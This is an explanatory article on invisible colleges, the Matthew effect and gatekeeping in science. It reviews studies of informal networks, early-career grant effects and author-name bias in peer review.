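# Invisible colleges, the Matthew effect and reputational gatekeeping in small scientific fields

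## What are invisible colleges, the Matthew effect and gatekeeping?

An invisible college is an informal network of scientists at many institutions who exchange ideas, drafts and news about one research area. The Matthew effect is the tendency of recognition and resources to go to those who already have them. A gatekeeper is someone, such as a journal editor or grant panel member, who decides whether others get published, funded, hired or heard. Sociologists of science developed these ideas mostly in the 1960s and early 1970s, and economists and philosophers have since taken them up.

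All three ideas apply together in small research fields. When only a few dozen people understand a topic well enough to judge work on it, those same people write the papers, referee them, advise the funders and train the newcomers, and most of them know one another. This may help good work gain recognition quickly, but it may also let a clique favor its own members. Both possibilities matter in any field that depends on a few judges. One example is AI safety, a young field, funded largely by philanthropy, that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm.

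### Price, Crane and the invisible college

The phrase "invisible college" goes back to the 1640s, when Robert Boyle used it in letters about a circle of English natural philosophers who exchanged ideas before the Royal Society existed. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, revived it in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Price had found that science doubled in size every 10 to 15 years, so its literature grew too fast for anyone to read it all. He suggested that the leading researchers in a specialty coped by keeping up with each other instead. They mailed drafts around, met at the same conferences and visited each other's laboratories, so they learned of new work well before it appeared in a journal.

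That was a conjecture, and Price wanted sociologists to test it. Crane (1989) recalls in *How Scientists Communicate* that Price brought a few researchers, including her, together for a small conference in his office. They started with the basic question of whether scientists in a research area actually talked to one another or just read each other's papers.

Diana Crane's main case was the branch of rural sociology that studies how farmers take up new techniques. For her 1972 book, *Invisible Colleges*, she added finite group theory, a branch of mathematics. She sent questionnaires to people who had published on the topic, asking whom they discussed their research with, whom they had worked with and who had influenced their choice of problems. She counted each name they gave as a tie, then traced indirect ties to see who could reach whom through intermediaries.

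Crane found that less productive scientists were connected through a highly productive core. A tie to even one member of this core brought a less productive colleague into a large network of influence and communication. The network was also open to outsiders, as her respondents named people who had never published in the area as often as people who had. She therefore compared it to a "social circle", a loose grouping with no membership list or clear boundary.

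Crane also described how such groups grow and die. At first a few people produce striking results, with hardly any social organisation. Then a productive core forms, sets the problems and recruits students, and the number of papers climbs steeply. Later the main problems run out or prove intractable, the group splits into narrower specialties, disputes multiply, and newcomers go elsewhere. One of her findings fits this account fairly well. Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer (1969), in *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques*, examined 25 years of publications from one area of sociology and found that about a third of the innovations had appeared by the time only 5 per cent of the authors had published there. Early entrants did a large share of the original work, so a fair allocation of credit would be somewhat concentrated on a field's founders.

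The survey evidence for a core is decent, but the evidence for the life cycle is weaker. Crane herself later called the model "highly speculative", and her data on ties came from a single point in time, so she never observed a network forming or dissolving. She described growth as an S-shaped curve, but an early reviewer objected that straight lines or simple exponentials fitted most of her graphs just as well. In 1989 Crane thought that later studies had mostly supported her, but a 1980s questionnaire study of 62 prolific education researchers found no robust support for the hypothesis.

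Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* includes a different criticism, more relevant to gatekeeping, that the invisible college approach treats circulation as if it were acceptance. A draft may circulate through the whole network without persuading anyone. Crane could show who talked to whom, but her questionnaires did not cover who had the power to reject work or on what grounds they used it.

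### Merton and the Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia, examined how scientists are rewarded. He drew mostly on long interviews that Harriet Zuckerman had held with American Nobel laureates in the early 1960s, together with scientists' letters, notebooks and biographies. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their work, while unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. As one physicist put it, "The world is peculiar in this matter of how it gives credit." Merton named the effect after a passage in the Gospel of Matthew, which says that whoever has will receive more and whoever has not will lose even what they have.

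Merton saw the effect mainly in two situations. When a famous scientist and an unknown one publish together, readers remember the famous name and assume the idea was that person's. When two scientists make the same discovery independently, the better-known one usually gets the credit. One laureate said that as a young man he was irritated to see a famous physicist praised for something he had also worked out, and that he was now probably getting credit for other people's ideas.

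The definition covers only "comparable" contributions. If eminent scientists get more recognition because they do better work, the reward system is working as intended and there is no Matthew effect in Merton's strict sense. Showing the effect therefore requires holding the contribution fixed and varying the reputation. Merton relied instead on testimony from laureates, which he called only "presumptive" evidence. He argued that it deserved some trust because laureates gained by the effect, whereas its victims might have had a motive to complain. That is a fair point, but laureates can be wrong about how good their rivals' papers were. Merton also proposed a proper test, comparing how soon and how widely others cited each version of a discovery made twice by scientists of very unequal rank. As far as he knew, nobody had done it.

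Merton also thought the effect did some good, though this is less often remembered. It is unjust to individual scientists, and damaging early in a career. But science is also a system of communication, and he cited estimates that any one chemist read only about half of 1 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. In a study of psychologists, the authors' identity accounted for between 15 and 23 per cent of readers' choices about what to read. If people who did important work before are more likely to do it again, the Matthew effect helps readers find important papers. One laureate said that if he left his name off a student's paper, perhaps nobody would read it, but if he put his name on, the student would not get enough of the credit.

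His figures on visibility are only suggestive. In a survey of more than 1,300 American physicists, 85 per cent on average knew the work of a given Nobel laureate, and 17 per cent knew the work of a given physicist without awards. We would expect this gap whether prizes bring attention or go to people whose work is already well known.

Relying on reputation is benign if readers use it to decide what to read and then judge the work for themselves. It becomes a problem when it replaces their judgment. Merton retold a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name had somehow been left off a manuscript he sent to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, but found merit in it after learning who had written it. Merton called editors, referees and others in their position the "gatekeepers of science". He said that next to nothing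 was known about how often they behaved like this, and that the subject remained largely "a matter of anecdote and heavily motivated gossip".

Near the end of the paper, Merton extended the idea from credit to money and people. Six universities had produced 22 per cent of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, and 69 per cent of those who later won a Nobel prize. In 1962 ten institutions received 38 per cent of all federal support. Merton called the process behind such figures cumulative advantage, meaning any process in which an early lead raises the chance of later gains. It differs from the Matthew effect proper because it can operate entirely on merit. A university that spots talented students early, teaches them well and then hires them will accumulate laureates even if nobody's work is misjudged. Merton himself described the leading universities as good at identifying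 exceptional talent. The concentration of laureates therefore does not show how much of it is unearned.

### Thank-you notes as a record of ties

Crane had to ask people whom they talked to. Economists and sociologists have since found a written record of much the same contacts in papers' acknowledgements, where authors thank colleagues for their comments. Rose and Georg (2021), in *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics*, found that 56 per cent of the researchers in their data appeared as commenters but never as authors. *The structure of informal support in the production of scientific knowledge* describes a network of acknowledgements in ten leading sociology journals that is more cohesive than the network of co-authors.

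The largest study of this kind covers political science. Danús, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *Informal connections outweigh coauthorship ties in academic impact*, explicitly set out to measure the invisible college. Their data, as Reissman, in *Want To Succeed in Academia*, describes them, comprise 129,750 journal articles by around 86,000 authors, from 2003 to 2023. They built one network that links co-authors and another from the acknowledgements, and compared each scholar's place in the two with three measures of success:

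- the number of articles published;
- the h-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a scholar's articles have at least *h* citations each;
- the Euclid score, which is the square root of the sum of squared citation counts, so that one heavily cited article counts for more than several moderately cited ones.

The informal network was larger, denser and less hierarchical than the co-author network, and a scholar's place in it predicted success better. Times Higher Education's *Informal research ties ‘more important’ than co-authorship* (2026) reports that about a quarter of scholars appeared in nobody's acknowledgements and that these scholars did significantly worse on standard citation measures. The gap remained when the team compared them with connected scholars of the same gender, seniority, region, methodological leaning and institutional prestige.

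This is good evidence that informal ties and success go together, and that working at a famous university does not fully explain the link. It is much weaker evidence that the ties cause the success. Matching can only remove measured differences. A political scientist with sharp ideas will write better articles, and colleagues will also want her comments on theirs. Success also feeds back, since people seek advice from those who already have a name. Sandra González-Bailón, the study's senior author, told Times Higher Education that effort put into such ties "will pay". That may be true, but the data do not establish that collecting more acknowledgements would benefit a scholar. *A network-based citation indicator of scientific performance* (2018) includes the same caution. Its matched comparison left the link between network position and citations almost as strong as before, but because of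 feedback and spillovers between colleagues, the link still could not be interpreted as a treatment effect.

The notes themselves may also be misleading, because authors may thank people for show or to influence which referees an editor picks. Economists have a saying, "Cite your friends, acknowledge your foes". The hope is that the editor will not send the paper to a foe who seems to have already seen it. Such thanks are probably not common enough to spoil the data. In finance journals, authors mostly list commenters alphabetically instead of putting the best-known names first, and more than half of the articles thank someone whom no other article thanks, which would do little to impress an editor.

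### What assigned discussants add

The deeper problem with acknowledgements is that authors choose whom to ask for comments. A strong paper by a well-liked author attracts strong readers, and it might have succeeded just as well without their comments. Cases where someone else picks the reader would be better evidence.

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation of academic economists, comes close to providing one. At its summer meetings, nearly every paper gets a discussant, an outside economist who comments on it in front of the audience. The session organiser picks the discussant, usually without input from the authors. In *Informal Intellectual Collaboration with Central Colleagues*, Georg, Opolot and Rose (2017) used this arrangement to ask whether a well-connected discussant helps a paper. They followed 389 published papers from the finance-related meetings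 and placed each discussant in a network built from the acknowledgements in six finance journals.

Their measure of being well connected was Bonacich centrality, which counts a researcher's ties, then the ties of those contacts, then the ties of *their* contacts, with a discount at each further step. In symbols, if G is the table of who is tied to whom and λ is the discount, the scores are

b = 1 + λG1 + λ²G²1 + λ³G³1 + …

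where 1 stands for a column of ones. The economists weighted the ties by each person's productivity and marked down those who spread themselves over many projects. The reasoning was that effort is contagious. If a colleague's hard work makes one's own more fruitful, people with many able contacts have the most reason to work hard, and whoever receives their comments gets the benefit.

Among the 161 papers published in the three top finance journals, having a discussant ranked 350th in the network rather than 450th was associated with about 2.5 more citations, compared with an average of 85. When the sample included every journal, the same difference in rank was associated with only 0.6 more citations. Across all 389 papers, those with a more central discussant were also more likely to be published in one of the top three journals.

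The design is better than acknowledgements at isolating cause because authors don't choose their discussants, so their charm, persistence and contacts cannot explain who discussed the paper. But organisers don't assign discussants at random, and they might give the most promising papers to the best-connected people. The economists looked for signs of this and found that authors with stronger citation records did not get more productive discussants; if anything, they got slightly less central ones. This suggests that organisers did not favour authors with stronger records, but they could still have favoured more promising papers, since they can see promise that a citation record doesn't capture. The main citation result also covers only papers published in a top journal, so it leaves out any that a poor discussion had kept out.

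The findings changed in later versions of the study. In *Discussants*, Georg, Opolot and Rose (2019) compared papers of similar quality with and without a discussant, and found that having one raised the chance of publication in a prestigious journal but not the number of citations. In the version published in *Research Policy*, also titled *Discussants*, Rose, Opolot and Georg (2022) reported no evidence that citations build up because discussants spread the word. They still found a link to publication in better journals, and it was stronger when the discussant was prolific and had experience as an editor. Discussants probably help papers get into better journals, but the later versions give little support to the claim that their position in the network brings citations.

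Three explanations for why editorial experience matters fit the result. Former editors may give better advice, which improves the paper. The study's preferred explanation is that discussants help journals learn which papers are good. A sceptic would add that former editors have friends who are current editors.

### Merit, information or favour

The same ambiguity occurs throughout the subject. Suppose, for example, that 100 people apply for ten grants. Twenty have worked with someone on the panel, and they win six of the grants. Their success rate is 30 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for everyone else.

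The reason could be merit. The panel members' laboratories may attract the best young researchers and train them well, in which case a panel of strangers would have chosen the same six. It could also be information. The twenty may be no better on average than the other eighty, but the panel has seen them work and knows which of them are good. It is less sure about strangers, and with only ten grants to give, it picks people it can be sure of. Or the reason could be favour, where the panel sets a lower standard for people it knows. All three explanations would produce the same grant counts and the same network map, with the money at the centre of a dense cluster.

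The obvious remedy is to compare connected and unconnected people whose work is equally good, but quality is hard to measure. Li (2026), in *Merit or networks*, points out that the usual measures available beforehand, such as past citations or the prestige of an author's university, are already influenced by the network. Citations gathered afterwards also depend partly on the author's fame and on the journal that published the paper.

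To get round this, Li had a language model score the ideas in 6,208 NBER working papers from their text alone, without authors' names. Among papers whose ideas the model rated only "fair", 1.9 per cent of those by unconnected authors reached one of the top five economics journals, compared with 14.1 per cent of those by highly connected authors. Careful execution mattered most for whether a paper was published in a journal at all. Connections mattered little for that, but a good deal for publication in the top journals.

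This improves on earlier comparisons, but it does not isolate favour. Li had trained the model on where past papers were published, so its scores partly reflected what the journals already tended to publish. When he substituted a general-purpose model without that training, the gap persisted, at 3.7 against 16.7 per cent in the lowest-scoring third. That deals with the circularity, but editors may still know something true about a paper or its author that a summary of the idea leaves out. Li calls his estimate conditional, not the effect of a randomised treatment.

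Carrell, Figlio and Lusher note in their work on reviewer ties that authors who know an editor may send more papers to that editor's journal, so researchers who look only at published papers will mistake the effect of these extra submissions for the editor's bias.

Different study designs rule out different explanations. Comparing grant applicants who scored just above and just below the funding line isolates the effect of the early win, because the two groups are nearly equal in merit. Hiding authors' names from reviewers removes favouritism, but it also removes what reviewers legitimately knew about the authors, so a change in the verdicts does not show which of the two caused it. Researchers can separate them by following the approved work afterwards. If reviewers were doing favours, the work they approved from people they knew should turn out worse than the work they approved from strangers,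 whereas if they were using good information, it should turn out at least as well. The distinction matters for policy because barring reviewers from judging people they know would prevent favours but also lose that information.

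## Does winning one grant cause later success?

An early grant seems to raise a researcher's chance of winning later ones, but most of the gap in later success between winners and losers exists because the winners were stronger applicants to begin with. The best evidence comes from comparing applicants who scored just above and just below a funding cutoff. In the largest such study, past winners did better mainly because they applied again more often, and reviewers did not score their new proposals any higher. An influential Dutch study found a bigger effect, and it is more plausible there that reviewers preferred past winners.

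### How regression discontinuity works

Regression discontinuity is a method that compares people just above and just below a cut-off, where which side they fall on is close to chance. Suppose 400 people apply for a grant, reviewers score them out of 100, and the funder pays for everyone who scores 80 or more. Ten years later we count how many have won another grant:

| Score | Applicants | Funded? | Won another grant later |
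| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70–74 | 100 | No | 10 |
| 75–79 | 100 | No | 14 |
| 80–84 | 100 | Yes | 24 |
| 85–89 | 100 | Yes | 28 |

Of the funded applicants, 26 per cent won a later grant, compared with 12 per cent of the rest. But on each side of the funding line, the later success rate rises by 4 percentage points from one score band to the next, because better applicants get higher scores and also win more grants later. If the first grant had made no difference, we would expect about 18 per cent of the 80–84 band to win again. The actual figure was 24 per cent, so the grant itself seems to have added 6 percentage points. The other 8 points of the 14-point gap reflect differences between the funded and unfunded applicants.

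Real studies use narrower bands. If Y is the later outcome, X the score and c the funding line, the effect of the grant is

lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

which is the average outcome as we approach the line from above, minus the average as we approach it from below.

This comparison only works if nothing else changes abruptly at the line. It would fail if applicants could push their own scores over the line, or if a panel raised its favourites' scores just enough to clear it. Researchers therefore check that the two groups were similar before the decision and that scores don't cluster just above the line.

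Many funders also don't follow the scores strictly, so studying their grants requires a "fuzzy" version of the method. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants just above the line and 20 per cent of those just below it get the money. Crossing the line then raises the chance of funding by 60 percentage points. If later success jumps by 3 points at the line, the effect of getting the grant is 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 points.

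Either way, the estimate applies only to borderline applicants. A grant might do more, or less, for someone whose proposal every reviewer loved.

### The Dutch early-career grants

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied the method to the main Dutch grant scheme for young scientists, which had given €2.4 billion to 3,660 people since 2000. Its early-career grant, the Veni, gives recent PhDs €250,000, and its mid-career grant, the Vidi, gives up to €800,000. The scheme suits the method because the funder followed the scores strictly, so every winner had outscored every loser. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

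Of the just-funded applicants, 26 per cent went on to win a Vidi, compared with 10 per cent of the just-rejected. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly, which is what we would expect if the grant caused the jump. Across four large Dutch and European grants, the just-funded had won about €40,000 more than the just-rejected after four years and about €180,000 more after eight, not counting the Veni itself. By then they had accumulated more than twice as much. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28 per cent of the just-funded were full professors, compared with 19 per cent of the just-rejected, though the statistical evidence for this result is weaker.

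An early grant could lead to a later one in two ways. Winners may apply more often (the application effect), or reviewers may score them higher (the review effect). Bol and colleagues found clear evidence of the application effect, as 59 per cent of researchers who had narrowly won early grants applied for a Vidi, compared with 40 per cent of those who had narrowly missed out. Further checks indicated that the rejected researchers who did not apply had mostly stayed in academia and had not moved abroad.

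Among those who applied, however, about 44 per cent of the just-funded succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of the just-rejected. On these figures, more frequent applications explain roughly 5 to 8 of the 16 percentage points, depending on which group's success rate is used in the calculation. The rest comes from the just-funded applicants' higher success rate.

Publications, citations and the h-index showed no jump at the funding line, either before the award or after it, so the winners apparently did not do better because the first grant had improved their record. One possible explanation is status, where a panel sees the earlier prize on the CV and takes it as a sign of quality, which is close to Merton's original claim about recognition. Another is that the grant gave its winners the time and resources to write a better second proposal. Bol and colleagues lean towards status and conclude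 that panels evaluate past winners more positively, but they acknowledge the other possibility and their data cannot rule it out.

### The case for rejection

A year later, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Early-career setback and future career impact*. They studied junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grant worth about $1.3 million over five years. They compared 561 applicants who narrowly won funding with 623 who narrowly missed it. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on all eleven characteristics the team measured, including past publications, citations and the standing of their institutions.

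The team estimated that one narrow rejection added a 12.6 per cent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the following ten years. Those who stayed published about as many papers as the just-funded, but more of their papers were hits, meaning that they ranked in the top 5 per cent by citations for their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of their papers were hits, compared with 13.3 per cent for the just-funded. The papers of the just-rejected were also more likely to report clinical trials and to be cited by them.

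The just-rejected did this with less money, receiving on average $290,000 less per person from the NIH in the first five years, although the difference disappeared in the next five. This seems hard to reconcile with the widening gap in the Netherlands. However, the NIH comparison covers only people who kept applying for or receiving NIH grants, so it leaves out rejected scientists who won nothing because they had given up.

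Wang and colleagues suggested that "what doesn't kill me makes me stronger". Another explanation is that rejection drove out the weaker scientists, so those who remained looked better. To test this, the team removed the just-funded scientists with the fewest hits and the most papers until the same share of each group remained. This should have made the just-funded group look as good as possible, but the just-rejected still did better. The team also checked whether the just-rejected had turned to more novel work, changed direction, found stronger collaborators or moved to other institutions, and none of these explained the difference.

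The Dutch study suggests that early winners get more funding later, and the American one suggests that early losers who persist do better work. Both could be true, since funding and citations are different outcomes. But if rejected scientists did better work, we might expect reviewers to notice and the funding gap to shrink.

### Fourteen programmes at once

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, tested both claims on the same data. They collected 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders: the Wellcome Trust in Britain, the Austrian Science Fund, the Luxembourg National Research Fund, and three Canadian funders, two federal and one in British Columbia. The study came from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) in London. eLife published it as a preprint in its *Meta-Research* collection, with three public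 reviews and an editorial assessment that rated it "important" and "convincing". The team has not yet published a revision in response to the reviews.

Among all early-career applicants, 26 per cent of those who won a first grant won a later one from the same funder, compared with 15 per cent of those who did not win the first. Near the funding line, the difference was only 20 per cent to 18 per cent. The team puts the effect of the grant at about 3 percentage points, presumably using unrounded figures, and attributes the other 8 points of the overall gap to differences between the applicants.

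Even those 3 points are uncertain, since only 1,699 applicants were close enough to the funding line to be included. The study reports a probability of 0.087 that the true difference is not positive, given the data and a neutral starting assumption. This is not an ordinary p-value, and it means there is about a 91 per cent chance that the early grant helped. That is decent evidence of some effect, but one much smaller than the Dutch one.

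The pooled figure also combines very different results from individual funders. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* overstates the finding when it says that the effect appeared across all funders and countries. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, 50 per cent of narrowly rejected applicants later won a grant, compared with 38 per cent of those narrowly funded. In Luxembourg the figures were 14 and 46 per cent, a bigger gap than in the Netherlands. For most individual funders, the difference near the funding line could easily be noise. The Luxembourg fund encourages its grantees to apply again, while the Canadian institutes offer bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants they turned down. These practices fit the idea that the size of the Matthew effect depends on how a funder treats people after the decision, though they don't prove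 it.

Traag and colleagues built a statistical model of all the applicants, not just the borderline cases. It gives each person an unobserved "quality" that influences how often they apply, how reviewers score them and how many citations they get. An earlier grant can also change each of these separately. The model can therefore estimate the application effect and the review effect for people of equal inferred quality.

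Winning a grant clearly increased later applications. Among applicants of average quality, 36 per cent of those who had been funded would be expected to apply again within five years, against 29 per cent of those who had not. The model assumes that applications arrive at a steady rate r, so the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−rt). The two percentages correspond to rates of about 0.089 and 0.068 a year, which means that past winners applied roughly 30 per cent more often. The team found this effect under every set of assumptions they tried, and for each funder they could analyse separately except the one in British Columbia.

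Past winners got no bonus in the review scores. If anything, they scored very slightly lower than equally good applicants without a grant, though this result changed with the assumptions and the funder. This is the strongest evidence available against the idea that reviewers simply back previous winners. It conflicts with the Dutch figures, where past winners also did better once they had applied. Dutch panels may put more weight on an applicant's past prizes. The conflict may also arise because the Dutch study inferred the advantage from who won, whereas Traag and colleagues looked at the scores, which panels do not always follow. I would not rule out a review effect in a competition where the panel knows the applicants' careers well and has little else to go on.

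### Why rejection can look like a tonic

The replication also offers an explanation for the American result. Wang and colleagues compared people who stayed in the NIH system, and whether someone stays depends on both the funding decision and how good they are. Statisticians call an effect shared by two causes a collider. Selecting people by a collider can make its two causes look linked even when they are not.

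Rejection can appear to improve researchers' work when it only changes who reapplies. A hypothetical sample consists of 100 just-funded and 100 just-rejected researchers. Half of each group are strong, and 20 per cent of their papers become hits. The other half are ordinary, with a hit rate of 10 per cent. Everyone writes the same number of papers, and the funding decision changes nobody's work. In the just-funded group, 30 strong and 30 ordinary researchers apply again. In the just-rejected group, 40 strong researchers do, but only 10 ordinary ones, because most of the ordinary ones lose heart. Among those who reapply, the hit rate is 15 per cent for the just-funded and 18 per cent for the just-rejected, because a larger share of the just-rejected reapplicants are strong.

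Regression discontinuity does not protect against this. The two groups of 100 are comparable because people landed on one side of the line or the other by chance, but people chose whether to reapply.

Removing weak researchers from the just-funded group may not solve the problem either. In the example, dropping 10 ordinary just-funded researchers would leave 50 on each side and raise the just-funded hit rate to 16 per cent, still below the rejected group's 18. The test fails here because strong researchers were more likely to reapply after a rejection than after a grant, which is plausible because the rejected ones still needed the money. But if rejection only ever discourages people, the removal test is sound, and Wang and colleagues have a better case than the replication suggests.

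Several of the replication's results point towards selection. Traag and colleagues measured citations relative to the average for the same field and year, so a score of 1 is average. Among applicants who reapplied, the just-rejected scored 6.35 between the two applications and the just-funded scored 3.90. But among all applicants near the line, including those who didn't reapply, the two groups had nearly the same citation impact. The just-rejected who reapplied had also been slightly ahead before their rejection, at 4.79 against 4.24, although this difference was small enough to be chance. When the team looked ten years ahead instead of five, the setback effect did not appear at any funder.

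One of the journal's reviewers went further than the team in arguing that the effect seemed to exist only at the Austrian Science Fund. Another suggested that early-career grants often require a new line of research, which takes time to attract citations. If so, newly funded researchers would look worse on citation measures for a few years even if their work was as good as before.

However, Wang and colleagues compared the earlier records of the people who remained and found no difference between the groups. The replication had only averages for each applicant, so it could not follow individual papers to see when the difference arose. Selection is a likely explanation, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the American result. Even if rejection does improve some people's work, only those who stay benefit, and it is much better established that others leave.

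### Where else rejected applicants can go

The small effect in the replication could be too large or too small. The data did not link applicants across funders, so a rejected researcher who won a grant elsewhere or moved abroad counts as having won nothing, which would exaggerate the Matthew effect. Most of the programmes also lacked a strict cut-off, so the team estimated where each one lay and compared the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. If panels decided close cases on something that also influences later panels, such as an applicant's age, its effect would be wrongly attributed to the grant. The two groups looked nearly identical on the available measures, which lessens this concern. The model's estimate of quality is also based only on citations and review scores, so it leaves out anything that neither captures.

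Grants from other funders complicate the comparison between winners and rejected applicants. In *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023) studied 6,777 applicants to the European Research Council, which runs Europe's largest competitive grant scheme and funds strictly in order of rank. Up to nine years later, applicants who narrowly won had not published more than those who narrowly missed out, nor had they published in better journals or been cited more. The winners' papers acknowledged more EU grants but no more grants in total, so the rejected applicants had apparently found money elsewhere.

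These figures count grants, not money, and include grants held by co-authors. The EU result probably also overstates the effect, because the economists dropped rejected applicants who later won a European Research Council grant, and those people would have narrowed the gap. The totals still came out even, which is more notable given this exclusion.

Ghirelli and colleagues also compared winners of all ranks with the best of the losers, tracking how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that the grants raised output in several fields, including chemistry and medicine, and the top-ranked winners seemed to account for most of the gain. A grant may well do more for them than for borderline cases. But the comparison assumes that the output of winners and losers would have followed parallel trends without the grants, and the output of top-ranked researchers may have been growing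 faster anyway.

The American evidence on later funding is broadly consistent with a modest Matthew effect. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, examined applicants for NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1996 to 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of a later research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and of a major independent award by 2.6 to 4.6 points. An earlier NIH study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren found that a grant made future funding more likely but had no significant effect on publications or citations. They thought unsuccessful applicants had probably found other funding.

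If that is right, grants should matter more where other funding is scarce, and the evidence roughly fits. In their review of earlier work, Ghirelli and colleagues describe a grant programme for scientists in the former Soviet Union when almost no other funding existed. It led to about two extra publications per scientist over three years and kept more of them in science. Studies of national grants in Chile and Argentina, where alternatives were also scarce, found one or two extra publications, though in Chile the papers were no better cited. A small field with one or two main funders may resemble these cases more than it resembles European science as a whole.

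Losing funding can also break up a research group. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied laboratories that depended on a single R01 grant and waited more than 30 days for its renewal. The interruption raised the probability that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 per cent. A lead researcher might recover and win the next grant, but a study of applicants would not include the staff who left.

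### Feedback, second chances and lotteries

If the Matthew effect works mainly through applications, funders should worry less about biased reviewers and more about good researchers who don't reapply after a rejection. The cheapest remedy is to tell rejected applicants how close they came. Bol and colleagues recommended this in 2018 because people who had only just missed out might otherwise think their chances were too poor to apply again. Vincent Traag made the same point in Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study*, and added that funders could offer bridge funding and career support to "talented but unlucky scientists".

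This is sensible advice, but none of these studies tested it. The replication could not establish why rejected applicants apply less often. They may have lost confidence, in which case a kind letter that includes their score could help a good deal. But if they no longer have a post from which to apply, they need bridge funding, and the letter will do very little. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that winners have more resources for writing applications, which feedback would not change either. A funder could test the advice by inviting a random half of its just-rejected applicants to reapply.

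Inviting people back means more applications for the same money, and so more rejections and more time spent on proposals. One of the replication's reviewers proposed shortening grants, for example from five years to four, so that more people could receive one, but admitted that shorter contracts would be more stressful.

Bol and colleagues also questioned whether reviewers should see an applicant's past awards. Hiding them would help if past awards strongly influence reviews, as they may in the Netherlands. On the evidence from the other six funders, it would achieve little.

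A more radical option is a partial lottery, in which the funder pays for the clearly best proposals, rejects the clearly weak ones, and draws lots among the rest. Reviewers disagree so much about proposals near the funding line that decisions there are already close to random, so a lottery loses less than one might expect. Traag and colleagues suggest that it could weaken the reputational effects of an early grant, because winning a draw is a poor signal of merit. It might also discourage the losers less, since they would know they had only been unlucky. Any advantage that comes from the money itself would remain, but it would be easy to measure, because a draw produces two comparable groups without having to estimate where the funding line was.

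## Does a famous name change how the same work is judged?

Yes, and the effect can be large when reviewers first read an unpublished paper, though it is much smaller for papers that have already been published and cited. The grant studies could not isolate this effect, because past winners and past losers submit different proposals. The studies in this section keep the work the same, or nearly so, and vary the name or status attached to it. It is harder to say whether reviewers are wrong to be swayed, since a good track record is some evidence that a paper is good.

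### One manuscript, two authors

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper by two members of their own team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the economics Nobel in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42. An editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Each saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers could not look it up.

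The cleanest comparison covers the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, so that any name first appeared on the manuscript itself:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended minor revision or acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

These recommendations matter because the journal eventually publishes 93 per cent of the papers it invites for revision after the first round.

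Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. The author's name seems irrelevant to judging a figure. The team suggests a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person makes people judge everything they do more favorably. Personal loyalty is a less likely explanation, because few of the reviewers can have known Smith and he would not learn who they were.

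Including a name in the invitation also changed who agreed to review. Of those who replied, 39 per cent accepted when they saw Smith's name, 31 per cent when they saw none and 29 per cent when they saw Inoua's. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they accepted were more lenient than those who found out later. Their reviews of his paper were no longer significantly worse than anonymous reviews, though reviews under Smith's name were still much better. Ordinary review with visible names may therefore hurt unknown authors less than the 65 per cent suggests.

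The experiment tested only one paper and one pair of names. Smith is a founder of experimental economics, so his name was about as impressive as any this journal's reviewers could see. The two names may also suggest different ethnic origins, so some of the penalty for Inoua may have nothing to do with status. Reviewers who saw no author's name were almost evenly split on whether to reject the paper, so a name could more easily change the decision.

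### A conference with two sets of reviewers

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested a wider range of papers. WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining, had always used single-blind review, where reviewers see the authors' names but authors don't see the reviewers'. In double-blind review, neither side sees the other's names. The organisers randomly split the reviewers into a single-blind group and a double-blind group, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group.

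They then estimated the odds that a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance:

odds = exp(a + b × quality + c × famous author + d × top university + e × top company + …)

The measure of quality was the average verdict of reviewers who had not seen the names. For papers of equal quality, a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, a top-50 university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. If a paper had a 25 per cent chance of a favourable review, a famous author would raise it to about 35 per cent and a top company to about 41 per cent. Average scores did not differ significantly between reviewers who saw the names and those who did not, so reviewers who saw them apparently favoured some authors at the expense of others instead of being kinder overall.

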